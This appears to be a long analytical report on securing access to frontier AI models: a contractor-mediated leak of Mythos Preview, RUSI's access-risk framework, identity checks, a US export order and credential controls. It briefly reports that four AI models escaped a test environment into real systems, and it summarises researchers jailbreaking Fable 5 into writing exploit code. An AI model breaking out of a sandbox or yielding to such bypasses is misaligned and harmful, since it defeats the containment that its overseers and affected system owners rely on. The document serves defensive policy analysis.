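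In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations to Project Glasswing, including some in power, water and healthcare. According to LeoDex's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to 150 orgs ahead of IPO filing*, each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Nothing indicates that Anthropic introduced these because of the April case. The requirements apply to organizations joining the program, while the group says it got access through a company that worked on Anthropic's models.

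Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26, before selling shares to the public. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the filing warns of unauthorized access by outsiders and by insiders, including people who might take jobs at Anthropic under false identities.

The filing also describes an error involving a testing partner. This was separate from the April case, in which outside people gained access to a model. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the error left a test environment connected to the internet, and that four AI models then got into real computer systems. NDTV calls the incident previously undisclosed, but Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) had reported what seems to be the same error in July.

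### How trust passed down the chain

If the group's account is right, the access depended on five decisions to trust someone. Much of the evidence for those decisions is not public.

| Who trusted whom | On what evidence | Who could withdraw the trust |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor trusted the LiteLLM software | It came from a widely used project | Mercor, by removing it; the project, by withdrawing the bad version |
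| AI developers trusted Mercor with details of their work | Contracts; any security checks are not public | The developers, but only for future work |
| Anthropic trusted the vendor with an environment for its models | Not public | Anthropic |
| The vendor trusted the worker | A contract for evaluation work; any vetting is not public | The vendor; Anthropic too, if it could tell the worker's access from other people's |
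| The worker trusted the group | A shared interest in unreleased models | The worker; anyone able to cut off the worker |

Meta's pause may keep new material away from Mercor, but no developer can take back what the thieves copied. If Anthropic changed its naming format, the new format would stay secret only until the next leak. The group's access to Mythos was easier to end because the group never had a copy of the model. Disabling the member's credential or closing the environment would end that access.

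Anthropic had the most power to act but knew the least about the group. It could shut the whole vendor environment, which would also stop everyone else's work there, but it seems to have learned of the group from a journalist. The worker knew who was using the model and apparently did not want to stop them. The vendor knew the worker and might have noticed one of its evaluators calling a model that was not part of the job if it kept records of model use and somebody read them, but nobody has said whether it did.

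Anthropic had presumably reviewed the vendor in some way, and the vendor had presumably checked the worker. The worker could then share the vendor's access with others without asking either company. The other members of the group had passed no check for this access, but their requests appeared to come from a company Anthropic had approved.

Williams took Anthropic's failure to detect the group as a sign that the model was less dangerous than advertised, reasoning that a company that believed its own warnings would have had excellent monitoring. But monitoring is poorly suited to this case because evaluators might well ask a model to build a website, so the group's requests would have looked like ordinary tests. If the worker had no business using Mythos, Anthropic could have stopped the group without monitoring, by keeping a list of approved accounts and refusing requests from all others.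 Williams's criticism is stronger if Anthropic had no such list, but nobody outside the company knows whether it did.

Lindner estimated that thousands of people at the selected companies probably had access, and considered a leak nearly inevitable. The group's account suggests that even more people had access, because a contractor's evaluator could reach Mythos too. The case became known only because somebody talked, and people who had found the same route and wanted to use Mythos for break-ins would have had good reason to keep quiet.

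### RUSI's framework for outside access

RUSI published its framework for giving outsiders access to advanced AI models in May 2026, a month after the Mythos story. Hurel and colleagues developed it with Google's support, through three workshops in late 2025 and consultations with experts. It covers companies and independent researchers that test closed models, whose weights are not public. It leaves out government regulators and does not deal with data companies such as Mercor.

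The framework describes access by depth. With "black-box" access, an evaluator can send requests and read the answers. "Grey-box" access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words, or lets the evaluator train the model further on their own data. "White-box" access includes the weights and full documentation of how the developer built the model.

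A table called the Access–Risk Matrix then rates how much each of eight kinds of access, from sending requests to using the developer's computing equipment, contributes to seven risks and one harmful outcome, "weaponisation", which means using the model to do real-world harm. A rating is high if the access is a main means of carrying out the attack, which would be much harder without it, medium if it makes the attack meaningfully easier, and low if it contributes only indirectly. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and expect users to adjust them to the context.

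Two rows fit the April case. One covers sending requests, which is all the group said it did. The other covers the tools and connections around a model, including model names and API credentials.

| Risk or outcome | Sending requests | Tools and connections | The April case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Medium | Not rated | None reported |
| Reconstruction of its methods | Low | Not rated | None reported |
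| Altering the model | Not rated | Not rated | Not possible by ordinary requests |
| Jailbreaking | High | Medium | None reported |
| Weaponization | Medium | Not rated | None, by the group's account |
| Accidental exposure | Low | Not rated | The naming format leaked, but through a theft |
| Credential compromise | Medium | Not rated | Possible, if the member shared a key |
| Access persistence | Medium | High | Possible, if the member's contract had ended |

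Bloomberg described the member's permission as current but the contract work as work the member had done, so the member may have kept the permission after the work ended.

The matrix probably understates two dangers. It rates kinds of access without considering what a particular model can do, so sending requests gets a medium rating for weaponization whether the model is Mythos or a much weaker one. An attacker who wants Mythos to find flaws in a bank's software needs only to send it requests, which would justify a high rating under the framework's own definition. The matrix also gives no rating for credential compromise through tools and connections, although Hurel and colleagues list it elsewhere as a risk of that kind of access. The April case is a good reason to add a rating.

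The framework also makes the developer responsible for technical safeguards, including multi-factor login, credentials that expire automatically, and connections that work only for an evaluator's defined task. Most other safeguards, such as vetting people and ending access when a contract ends, are joint duties. A stricter login would not have kept the group out if the member was willing to log in for the others, and automatic expiry would have helped only if the member's work was over. A connection limited to the member's task would have blocked the request for Mythos even if the group guessed correctly, unless the task was to test Mythos. In that case, protection would have depended mainly on choosing and supervising the worker.

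### Why developers let outsiders in

Closing vendor environments would remove this route, but it would also stop work that developers and the public rely on. Developers know their models best and do most of the testing, but they are under commercial pressure and can miss things. Outside evaluators can confirm or dispute their results and try methods the developer did not think of. Hurel and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. An EU code of practice commits its signatories to giving outside evaluators enough access, information, time and resources, including, where appropriate, versions of a model without its usual safeguards.

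In the institute's tests, Mythos completed a simulated 32-step cyberattack in several attempts, according to eWeek, a job that typically takes professionals days. Outside tests like this one gave people much more evidence for judging whether the model was dangerous, as Anthropic said, or the warnings were marketing, as Altman said.

Evaluators often want deeper access than the group had. Those who can only send requests can try a limited number of them and may misjudge why a model answers as it does. Deeper access could make tests more reliable, but it would also do more damage in the wrong hands. Developers vary widely in how much access they give outsiders, and some give almost none to unreleased models. Hurel and colleagues argue that fear of leaks is holding back independent testing, and that agreed rules for secure access would allow more of it.

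Data companies like Mercor instead supply people who write examples, grade answers and correct mistakes, often in fields where a developer has few experts of its own. Some of this work, such as grading saved answers, needs no live access to a model. Testing how a new model behaves over a long conversation does require live access, and testers need it while hardly anyone else may use the model if their work is to be useful before release.

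## Identity checks and the June 2026 order on foreign users

Identity checks verify the person who opens or holds an account, not everyone who uses it. The evaluator in the Mythos Preview case may have passed every check that Anthropic and its vendor required, but the friends who used the model with the evaluator's help had passed none. Providers still tightened identity checks in 2026. In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of its two newest models, and Anthropic found that it could not tell which users were foreign.

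### Whom each check verifies

The oldest check, a phone number and a matching bank card, shows only that somebody controls both. The merchants who supply relays sell phone numbers and cards, so both may belong to people who never use the account.

Organizations have to provide more information. Under Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, a business gives its legal name, address and registration number. The person who completes the form shows a photo ID and may have to take a selfie. The registration number proves that the company exists but not who owns it, which is what Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers depends on.

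OpenAI has a similar rule, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu's *OpenAI与Anthropic要求用户验证身份，AI匿名时代终结* (2026). An organization that uses OpenAI's API must verify itself with a person's physical ID, and one document can verify only one organization every 90 days. A reseller who wanted 200 verified organizations within three months would need 200 people's documents. Resellers can still pay people for the use of their documents, so Huxiu overstates the rule's effect when it concludes that the rule completely stops them from registering accounts in bulk and reselling them. ChatGPT subscriptions fall under a different rule. OpenAI estimates each user's age from behavior and asks for an ID when it mistakes an adult for a minor, so a pooled account whose activity looks like an adult's may never face the check.

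In April 2026, Anthropic began requiring selected users to pass a photo-ID check run by a company called Persona. The user holds up a passport, driver's license or national identity card and may have to take a live selfie with a phone. Anthropic may require the check when someone tries to use certain capabilities, during routine checks of its platform, or for other safety and legal reasons. The check shows that the person in front of the camera matches the document, but not who uses the account later.

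Many users never see the identity check. Qian reports using Claude from mainland China, through a connection in Singapore, without triggering it. This is one person's experience, but it shows that being in a banned country does not by itself trigger a request for ID.

The strictest checks apply to models that are not on general sale or that have fewer safeguards. In June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* names OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Trusted Access for Cyber as a comparable program for security researchers and companies. Such programs vet people before giving them tools that could also help an attacker. RUSI adds that some researchers with access do not understand what kind of access they have or how far they may test a model.

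| Check | What the provider learns | Who can remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Phone and card | Somebody controls the number and the card | The user, if a merchant supplied both |
| Organization | The company exists, and one person acted for it | Its owners, staff, contractors and end users |
| Photo ID and selfie | One person matched one document | Anyone who uses the account afterwards |
| Vetted access | The developer or government accepts the organization or researcher | Staff and contractors who share the access |

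### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was open to the public. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter barred it from giving either model to foreign nationals anywhere without a license and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's report, carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The law firm HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer within hours.

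Lutnick gave no reason in the letter. Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, said the method made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic answered that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. The order restricted who could use the model, although the dispute was about what it would do for any user.

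### Why Anthropic could not cut off only foreigners

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, said only that the company had to disable the models for everyone to ensure compliance. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on June 30, explained that the order took effect at once and that Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

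To comply with the export rules, Anthropic would have had to find out which of its users were foreign persons. The rules defined a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, according to *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog. Companies not incorporated in the United States also count. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the license requirement covered both sending the models abroad and releasing them to a foreign person inside the country. Lawyers call the second a "deemed export" because the law treats it as a shipment to that person's home country.

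Anthropic could have blocked most users abroad by their internet addresses, as it already does in China. That would have missed, for example, a Canadian engineer living in Seattle. The engineer may have an American phone number, bank card and address, so nothing in the account would distinguish them from a U.S. citizen.

Even if every user had passed Anthropic's photo-ID check, it would not have shown which of them the order covered. The check accepts driver's licenses, which American states also issue to foreign residents. A foreign passport shows nationality but not whether the holder is a permanent resident, and the order did not cover permanent residents. Anthropic would have needed immigration documents from foreign passport holders and proof of citizenship from people who had shown only a license. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people.

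Checking business customers' users was harder still, because Anthropic does not know their staff. If a contractor's developer used Claude through a customer's Amazon account, Anthropic would have had to ask Amazon, which would have had to ask the customer, which would have had to ask the contractor. Anthropic could not have done this for every customer on a Friday evening.

The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, whom the company could probably have identified, since American employers check their workers' right to work. Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that barring them from the model might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw that worried the government.

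*The Off Switch* (2026), by the law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka, calls the episode a privacy paradox, arguing that Anthropic's choice not to collect its users' nationality made the shutdown much larger. This is probably right about individual subscribers, but the argument is much weaker for businesses, whose employees and contractors have no direct relationship with Anthropic. A company facing criminal penalties would also have had reason to doubt the nationalities its users reported.

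HSF Kramer writes that Anthropic changed its privacy policy while the order was in force to say that it may collect citizenship and nationality, presumably to comply. The dates do not fit this account well, because PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* (2026) reports that Anthropic published the new policy on June 8, four days before the order. Anthropic's own summary, *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, mentions checks of age and identity but not nationality. The policy took effect on July 8 and covers only the Free, Pro and Max plans, so it would not help Anthropic sort its business customers' employees by nationality.

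### How the order ended

On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, which exempted the listed organizations "and their foreign national employees", along with Anthropic's own. Access now depended on a person's employer, which Anthropic could check, instead of their nationality. Each organization then had to control who used its access. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, and Fable 5 stayed off for everyone.

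He withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) lists the commitments behind the decision. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and report them, to work with the government on how it releases models, and to disclose malicious use of the two models. It had also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but refuses more harmless programming requests. None of the published commitments requires Anthropic to learn its users' nationality. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls, and if it did so at equally short notice, Anthropic would probably have to shut everyone out again.

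The government may also have lacked the power to issue the order. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had published three opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill to extend export controls to remote access passed the House in January, which suggests that its supporters thought existing law did not cover it. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on June 23. The counterargument is that remote access may transfer some of the technology through distillation. The Harvard essay argues that this is unlikely to persuade a court. The export rules already let companies give foreigners in the United States finished programs, although a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from them.

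Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order had not needed review by other agencies, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate, he said companies now knew that his bureau had tools to limit a model's distribution. OpenAI had already limited the initial release of its next models to a small group of partners whose names it shared with the government, at the government's request.

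### What lawyers told customers to record

Law firms advised customers to gather the information that Anthropic lacked. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) suggested that a company work out:

- which users, business units and countries had access to either model;
- whether any foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, could use the models directly or indirectly;
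- which internal tools, AI agents and outside services sent requests to the models, including as an automatic fallback;
- when access stopped, and which model replaced the suspended ones.

The firm advised keeping records of the last item. HSF Kramer added that businesses should review their own customers' access, their supplier contracts and their plans for suddenly losing access to a model.

Indirect access is the hardest part of this advice. An employee who never logs in to Claude may still use it through a sales program or a coding tool that sends requests under the company's key. If every program shares one key, the company can only list everyone who could have used each program. Separate credentials for each person or tool would make that list more precise. They would also make a leaked or borrowed key easier to find, so the advice is useful even if there is never another such order.

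Recording employees' nationality also carries legal risk. In older guidance on export-controlled work, the US Justice Department warns that employers should generally not limit hiring by citizenship or immigration status unless a law, regulation, government contract or executive order requires it. A manager who hired only citizens to comply with the June order could therefore break the law.

### Qian's case against the checks

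Qian argues that each control creates a market for evading it, as phone and card checks did for the merchants who supply relays. She describes two ways to get past the photo ID and selfie check. One is to forge the document or the face with AI. The other relies on middlemen who recruit real people in poorer countries in Africa and Latin America to complete the check in person.

Qian's closest precedent is Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that scanned people's irises to prove that each user was a different person. Traders collected scans from people in Cambodia and Kenya and sold them for under $30. Qian mainly objects to what happens to such people afterwards. Buyers of cheap Claude tokens will probably never learn that these people exist. But someone who buys a person's face and documents can use them to open a bank account or invent an employment record, and that person may be held legally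 responsible for a fraud committed in a country they have never visited.

This part of the argument is serious but thinly documented. Qian bases her account of the recruiting on informal conversations and her own background research, and she does not describe anyone whose identity was used to open a Claude account. The Worldcoin trade shows that such a market can form quickly when there is money in it.

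### What friction can do

Anthropic justifies its check by saying that responsibility for powerful technology starts with knowing who uses it. A more practical defense is that even a check people can beat can be useful if it makes each false account more expensive. Qian accepts that blocking raises the cost of access. How much this matters depends on the kind of account the reseller uses.

If a verified identity costs $30, the upper end of the iris-scan price, opening accounts for Anthropic's free credit would be unprofitable, because each account brings in only about 70 cents. The effect on a $200 monthly subscription is small. At the usual Chinese relay price, a relay would have to draw about $1,640 of usage from the plan to break even, up from about $1,430. The true price of an identity may be higher than $30, since a live selfie with a passport needs more cooperation than a scan someone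 has already collected.

At this price, identities for the nearly 5,000 accounts in Alibaba's first pool would have cost about $150,000, which hardly matters to a large company. Finding 5,000 people would be harder than paying them, and riskier, since any recruit might talk and the police might find any recruiter. Identity checks therefore put the most pressure on small operators who rely on free credit and on anyone who needs many accounts quickly.

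Supporters can also argue that identity checks leave a useful record. If a subscriber rents out seats on a plan, the provider can use the verified name to ban and perhaps sue them. If the identity itself was rented, investigators will first find the person who lent it, who may know the recruiter or may have met a stranger once in a market. The record could help expose the trade, but it could also get the wrong person into trouble if investigators treat the person named as the culprit rather than as a witness.

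Identity checks at sign-up protect against false accounts, but no identity check would have stopped the thefts at METR or OpenCode, because the stolen credentials belonged to real customers who would have passed. A provider could ask for a new selfie when an account suddenly behaves differently, which might catch a thief who has taken over a subscription. This would not work for a program that sends requests with an API key, since no one is there to take the selfie. Skilled criminals can also avoid every check by running an open-weight model.

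### Privacy and exclusion

Identity checks also create a privacy risk for honest customers. Persona, not Anthropic, holds the images of their IDs and faces, which concentrates them in one company's systems. Anthropic says it can view the images when necessary, for example to decide an appeal, but does not copy them or train models on them. A leak of these images would be harder to remedy than a leaked API key, which a customer can replace within minutes, because customers cannot change their faces.

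The libertarian Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* opposes making such checks a general legal duty, arguing that they would deter lawful speech, slow innovation and expose private information. It considers a law that would require AI developers to monitor customers who do security work. A developer would ask each company how many accounts it wanted, what share of them would do such work and what the work was, and keep its logs for at least 30 days. The paper argues that regulators would probably cover both dangerous and routine security work because they could not easily separate the two. Some firms would then leave the field rather than comply, and fewer people would find and repair flaws.

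Such laws are usually modeled on banking rules, which require American banks to report cash transactions above $10,000. Requests to an AI model have no comparably clear trigger, because a request to find flaws in software reads much the same whether it comes from the software's owner or an attacker.

Cato wants governments to try heavier penalties, better-funded enforcement and better basic security first. These are weak substitutes for identity checks here, because many relay operators work in countries where American police cannot arrest them. Cato objects to checks on ordinary use but accepts that they may make sense for early access to the most advanced systems, so it has much less to object to in a program like Glasswing.

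Identity checks also shut some people out. Anthropic accepts IDs from most countries but rejects digital and temporary paper IDs. Someone whose only ID is a temporary paper one would fail the check and could only fill in a help form. People in unsupported countries fail regardless of their documents.

RUSI raises the same concern about vetted access. It accepts that there are reasonable arguments for tiered access, but asks who sets the tiers, by what published criteria, and how a rejected applicant can appeal. It also contrasts two ways for governments to get access to models. The EU's AI Office can demand access under powers set out in the AI Act, while a US executive order of June 2 sets up a voluntary review of new models before release, with a classified threshold for which models it covers. RUSI warns that allied countries, having watched Fable 5 vanish overnight, may turn to open-weight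 models, which come with no identity check and many of which are Chinese.

### Evidence that would decide it

Anthropic knows how many of the accounts it asked for an ID were abandoned, how many passed, and how many of those that passed it later banned for resale. It also knows how many honest customers failed and won an appeal. These are the most useful figures for judging the check, but Anthropic does not appear to have published any of them. Because it asks only some accounts for an ID, it could also run a randomized test by taking accounts with the same warning signs, asking a random half for an ID, and comparing how many in each half turned out to belong to a pool. Qian would be largely right if many checked accounts passed and still turned out to belong to resellers, while the check's supporters would be largely right if resellers abandoned most of their accounts when asked for an ID.

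Prices would also help show whether identity checks work. If they do, accounts that have passed a check should remain much more expensive than accounts that have not. If evasion becomes an industry, that gap should shrink as suppliers get better at it. The rise in average account prices that Google found on underground forums in 2026 fits the supporters' view, but it has other possible explanations. Lenhard's ranking, published two months after Anthropic introduced its check, still included relays with discounts of more than 94%, though those relays may have drawn on cloud credits or other companies' tools, which Anthropic's check does not cover.

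Alibaba's campaign began in May, after Anthropic had introduced its selective ID check, so large pools of accounts were still possible. Anthropic has not disclosed whether it asked any of those accounts for ID, so it is unclear from this case whether a wider check would have stopped them.

There is even less evidence about the people whose identities resellers use. Persona could look for one face appearing with several documents, or for many unrelated people completing the check from the same phone or address, which would suggest a recruiter. Police cases and interviews in the places where agents recruit would show how much people were paid, what they thought they were agreeing to, and what happened to their documents later. Nobody seems to have done this work for AI accounts yet.

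## What limits the damage from a stolen or shared credential

An identity check tells the provider who opened an account, but a thief uses an account that a real customer opened. After a theft, the cost depends on how fast the thief can spend and how long the credential keeps working:

loss = rate of use × time until somebody disables the credential

The thief who used METR's key spent about $600,000 of credits in three weeks, or roughly $28,600 a day. A daily limit of $5,000 on the key would have held the loss to at most $105,000 over those 21 days. The loss might have been much lower still, because the key would have stopped working on the first afternoon and METR would have had a reason to investigate. But METR's own experiments use huge numbers of tokens, so a limit that low might also have interrupted its work.

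Other thieves spend far faster. The company whose stolen keys supplied the reseller Jet Night lost nearly $1 million in under eight hours, or about $125,000 an hour. An employee who checked the bill every morning could have missed the theft until it was over. At that rate, someone would have had to disable the keys within about five minutes to hold the loss to $10,000.

The delay lasts until the usage appears in a report, someone notices it, and that person finds and disables the right key. The lag in usage reports that cost one developer $15,400 can also weaken a spending cap. If a provider checks the cap against figures that are ten minutes old, a thief spending $125,000 an hour can exceed it by about $20,800.

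### Finding leaked keys and disabling them

If a scanner like GitGuardian's reports a leaked key to the provider that issued it, the provider can disable the key without waiting for the owner. In February, The Hacker News (2026) quoted a statement that Google had taken measures to detect and block leaked keys used to access Gemini.

Automatic revocation would help most when owners remove a key from a web page but forget to disable it, as many did after Demir and colleagues warned them. The scanner still has to find the key before a thief does. Thieves also run scanners, and Help Net Security reports that one group tested the keys it collected from GitHub with requests too small to trigger the victims' security alerts.

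A provider that disables a key by mistake may shut down a customer's product. Anthropic's console partly addresses this by letting an administrator disable a key and later re-enable it, whereas deleting a key is permanent. Scanning public places also cannot find a key in an email, on an infected laptop or in a contractor's private files.

### Credentials that expire

A short-lived credential limits the loss even if nobody notices the theft. The master key that led to LiteLLM's second malicious release was public for 136 days before an attacker used it. With a 30-day lifetime, it would have expired at least 106 days before the attack.

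This table applies the two rates above to a thief who copies a credential just after its issue and cannot get another.

| Lifetime of the credential | Loss at METR's rate | Loss at the Jet Night victim's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | About $200 | About $20,800 |
| 1 hour | About $1,200 | About $125,000 |
| 12 hours | About $14,300 | Nearly $1 million, the whole loss |
| 30 days | $600,000, the whole loss | Nearly $1 million, the whole loss |

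People cannot paste in a new key every ten minutes, so short lifetimes depend on software that renews the credential. Anthropic made such a system generally available on June 17, 2026, in Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026). A workload is a program running on a server, and federation means that Anthropic accepts another system's statement about which program it is. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* describes the exchange:

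1. The cloud platform or other system that runs the program gives it a signed identity token, a short statement of which program it is.
2. The program sends this token to Anthropic and names a rule that the customer set up earlier. The rule might accept only one program from one company's production servers.
3. Anthropic checks the signature and compares the statement with the rule.
4. If they match, Anthropic returns an access token. It lasts between one minute and 24 hours, with a default of one hour, but never more than twice the time left on the identity token, except that the minimum is one minute.
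5. The program uses the access token for its requests and starts the exchange again two minutes before it expires.

By default, Anthropic accepts an identity token with a unique identifier only once, so a stolen copy of a used token won't work. Each program can also have its own service account, which makes its requests easier to trace.

The system still depends on the security of whatever proves the program's identity. Anthropic warns that a long-lived secret earlier in the sequence, such as a permanent cloud key that can produce identity tokens, can undermine it. This is a serious limit, because most of the break-ins that Google and Mandiant studied began with a stolen cloud credential. A thief with that kind of access may be able to request new tokens for as long as the access lasts.

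Old keys can also remain in use after a company sets up federation, because Anthropic's software uses the API key when a program has both. The company could see that everything works and still depend on a key that never expires. Anthropic tells customers to remove the old key from the program's settings, check which credential the program uses, and then delete the key.

Besides its short-term Bedrock keys, AWS documents tools for Claude Platform on AWS that turn a customer's AWS login into a key that lasts 12 hours by default. The customer can limit the key to one workspace, a division of its account. An identity needs a specific permission to use any API key on the platform, so an administrator can withhold that permission and require signed requests instead.

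Phone and computer apps need another method, because users can inspect anything inside an app. Anthropic now supports App Attest, an Apple service that confirms an installation is a genuine, unmodified copy of a registered iPhone or Mac app. After this check, Anthropic gives the device a token that lasts an hour and works only for sending messages to Claude. This addresses the exposed keys and open routes that Gao and colleagues found in iPhone apps, but only in apps whose developers adopt it. It does not stop someone from using the genuine app heavily.

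### Tying a credential to one machine

Even a short-lived access token works for anyone who copies it until it expires. Under two internet standards, a copied token is not enough on its own, because the sender must also prove possession of a private key, a secret number that signs data but is never sent with the request.

Under mutual TLS, the program and the server both identify themselves when they open an encrypted connection, whereas ordinarily only the server does. The program presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key, and the server links the access token to that certificate. If a thief sends the token without holding that key, the server refuses it.

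DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) does this within each request. The program signs a small statement containing the web address it is calling, the time and an identifier for that request. The access token contains a fingerprint of the program's public key, which lets the server check the signature. A thief who copied an old request could not use its statement at another address, and a server that remembers identifiers would reject the statement if it were sent again.

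Both methods depend on keeping the private key on the machine. If the key sits in an ordinary file, an infostealer can take it along with the token. A security chip can prevent this by signing on request without releasing the key, but an intruder who controls the machine can still use the chip to sign. METR's attacker had added a login credential to the researcher's server, so binding the key to that server might only have forced the attacker to send requests through the server. METR would then have ended the theft by shutting it down.

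Anthropic's API keys and federation tokens are both bearer credentials, so someone who copies one can use it. AWS's signed requests come closer to preventing this, but only if the customer stores the signing secret where software cannot copy it.

### Keys that do less

A customer can also restrict where a credential works. Anthropic's keys can be limited to one workspace, and an administrator can turn on IP allowlisting, which refuses requests from internet addresses outside a list. A thief who used a copied key from an unlisted address would get an error.

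Restricting a key to a list of approved IP addresses works well for a server that always uses the same connection, but poorly for a programmer who works from trains and hotels, unless the employer routes all work through its own network. Customers of a service like OpenCode, which held their keys, could have restricted those keys to the service's addresses. That would have protected them if the thieves copied the keys and used them elsewhere, but not if the thieves sent requests from inside the service.

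Restricting a key to particular models can block access to the others and slow a thief's spending. If the evaluator's account in the Mythos Preview case had covered only the models needed for the job, the friends would have been refused access even if they guessed the right name. A thief limited to a model that costs a fifth as much per token can spend only a fifth as fast under the same token limit.

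### Caps and alerts

An alert helps only if somebody reads it, whereas a cap works at three in the morning.

The main argument against caps is that a legitimate surge in demand looks much like theft. A shop's chatbot might reach its cap on the busiest day of the year. A thief who wanted to harm the shop could also use up the cap, which would cost the shop less than uncapped theft but take the chatbot offline. A company that earns more from an hour of service than it could lose in an hour of theft may reasonably prefer an alert to a cap.

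Small customers with steady use have much less reason to avoid a spending cap. A cap of $1,800, ten times the Mexican company's normal monthly spending, would have cut its $82,314 bill by about 98%. A larger company can give each product its own key and budget, so reaching one cap doesn't stop the other products.

Prepaid credit also caps spending if the account does not buy more automatically. METR's free credits had no cap. METR added spending alerts, reduced false alarms, made its credentials expire sooner, began monitoring for unusual key use, and required a security review before researchers put apps online. Reducing false alarms probably matters as much as adding alerts, because METR's staff had learned to ignore strange errors.

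An intruder who can create new identities can get around a cap that applies to each identity separately. In one of Google's cases, an intruder did this by repeatedly creating and deleting service accounts. Anthropic applies rate limits to federation tokens by workspace, so a second service account in the same workspace would not add to the allowance. An intruder with administrator rights might still change the limits or open another workspace. A cap is safer if raising it requires a second person's approval, or at least produces an alert that the intruder cannot switch off.

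These are the main controls that providers have documented as of late 2026:

| Control | Examples |
|---|---|
| Blocking leaked keys automatically | Google, for Gemini |
| Credentials that renew and expire | Anthropic, from one minute to 24 hours; AWS, up to 12 hours for short-term Bedrock keys |
| A new signature for each request | AWS, including for Claude Platform on AWS |
| Limits on where a key works | Anthropic, by workspace or network address; Google, through keys that work only for Gemini by default |
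| A ceiling on spending | Anthropic, when it sells credits in advance |
| Monitoring across requests without the provider keeping readable copies | Anthropic, in public beta; OpenAI, for approved customers |

### Which control fits which incident

No single control would have covered every case. The table shows where each incident began, a control that would probably have reduced the harm, and what harm would have remained.

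| Incident | Link that failed | Control | What would have remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-2139, 2024 | Customers' long-lived Azure keys, some of them public | Short-lived logins instead of keys | Theft by an intruder on a customer's own server |
| Mexican company, February 2026 | A Gemini key; how the thief got it is disputed | Cap at ten times normal monthly spending | A loss of about $1,800 |
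| METR, March 2026 | A researcher's server that let everyone in | Network limit on the key and a daily cap | Requests sent through the server, up to the cap |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | By the group's account, a worker at a contractor | Permission for named models only | Access, if the job included testing Mythos |
| CrowdStrike's case, May 2026 | A long-lived key to a cloud identity | Short-lived credentials and a ban on switching on AI services | Use by an intruder able to change the ban |
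| Jet Night's victim, 2026 | Stolen API keys | Cap that the provider checks within minutes | The cap, plus spending during the delay |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | A leaked key that nobody cancelled | Automatic expiry | Use before the expiry date |
| OpenCode, October 2026 | A service that stored customers' keys | Network limits and a cap on each key | Requests sent from inside the service |
| Poison Claude, 2026 | Probably AWS's offer of free credit | Smaller credits or stricter sign-up | Accounts that still cost less than their credit |
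| Alibaba's account pools, 2026 | The account holders themselves | Comparison of accounts with each other | Pools whose accounts share few visible traits |

In the last two rows, unlike the others, the account holder was not a victim. Controls that keep strangers away from a credential have no effect when the account holder wants strangers to use the account.

### Customers who share on purpose

Tying credentials to machines would hurt relays that depend on stolen keys, since those keys would stop working once they left the victim's computer. A relay operator who buys an account could still share access, because the operator has the password, the machine and the private key. The operator can install any certificate the provider requires and let a thousand customers send requests through that machine, all with valid signatures.

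Address limits have the same weakness, because a relay already sends requests from its own server and its operator would put that server on the list of allowed addresses. App Attest could make it harder to imitate a coding tool on a Mac, but an operator might run the real tool on Macs and pass customers' requests into it. That would cost more than copying the tool's connection, so App Attest would still give some protection against sellers who depend on nearly free supply.

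A pool operator can get around per-account spending caps by spreading use over many accounts. Under a $5,000 daily cap, six accounts could use as much as METR's thief did. If the provider lowered the cap to $100, the operator would need 286 accounts, and Alibaba's first pool had nearly 5,000. Lower caps force resellers to find more identities and payment cards, but they also inconvenience honest customers, who cannot spread their work over hundreds of accounts without breaking the rules. To stop a pool, the provider has to identify which accounts belong to it, and that requires some record of what the accounts did.

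### Monitoring and customers who want nothing kept

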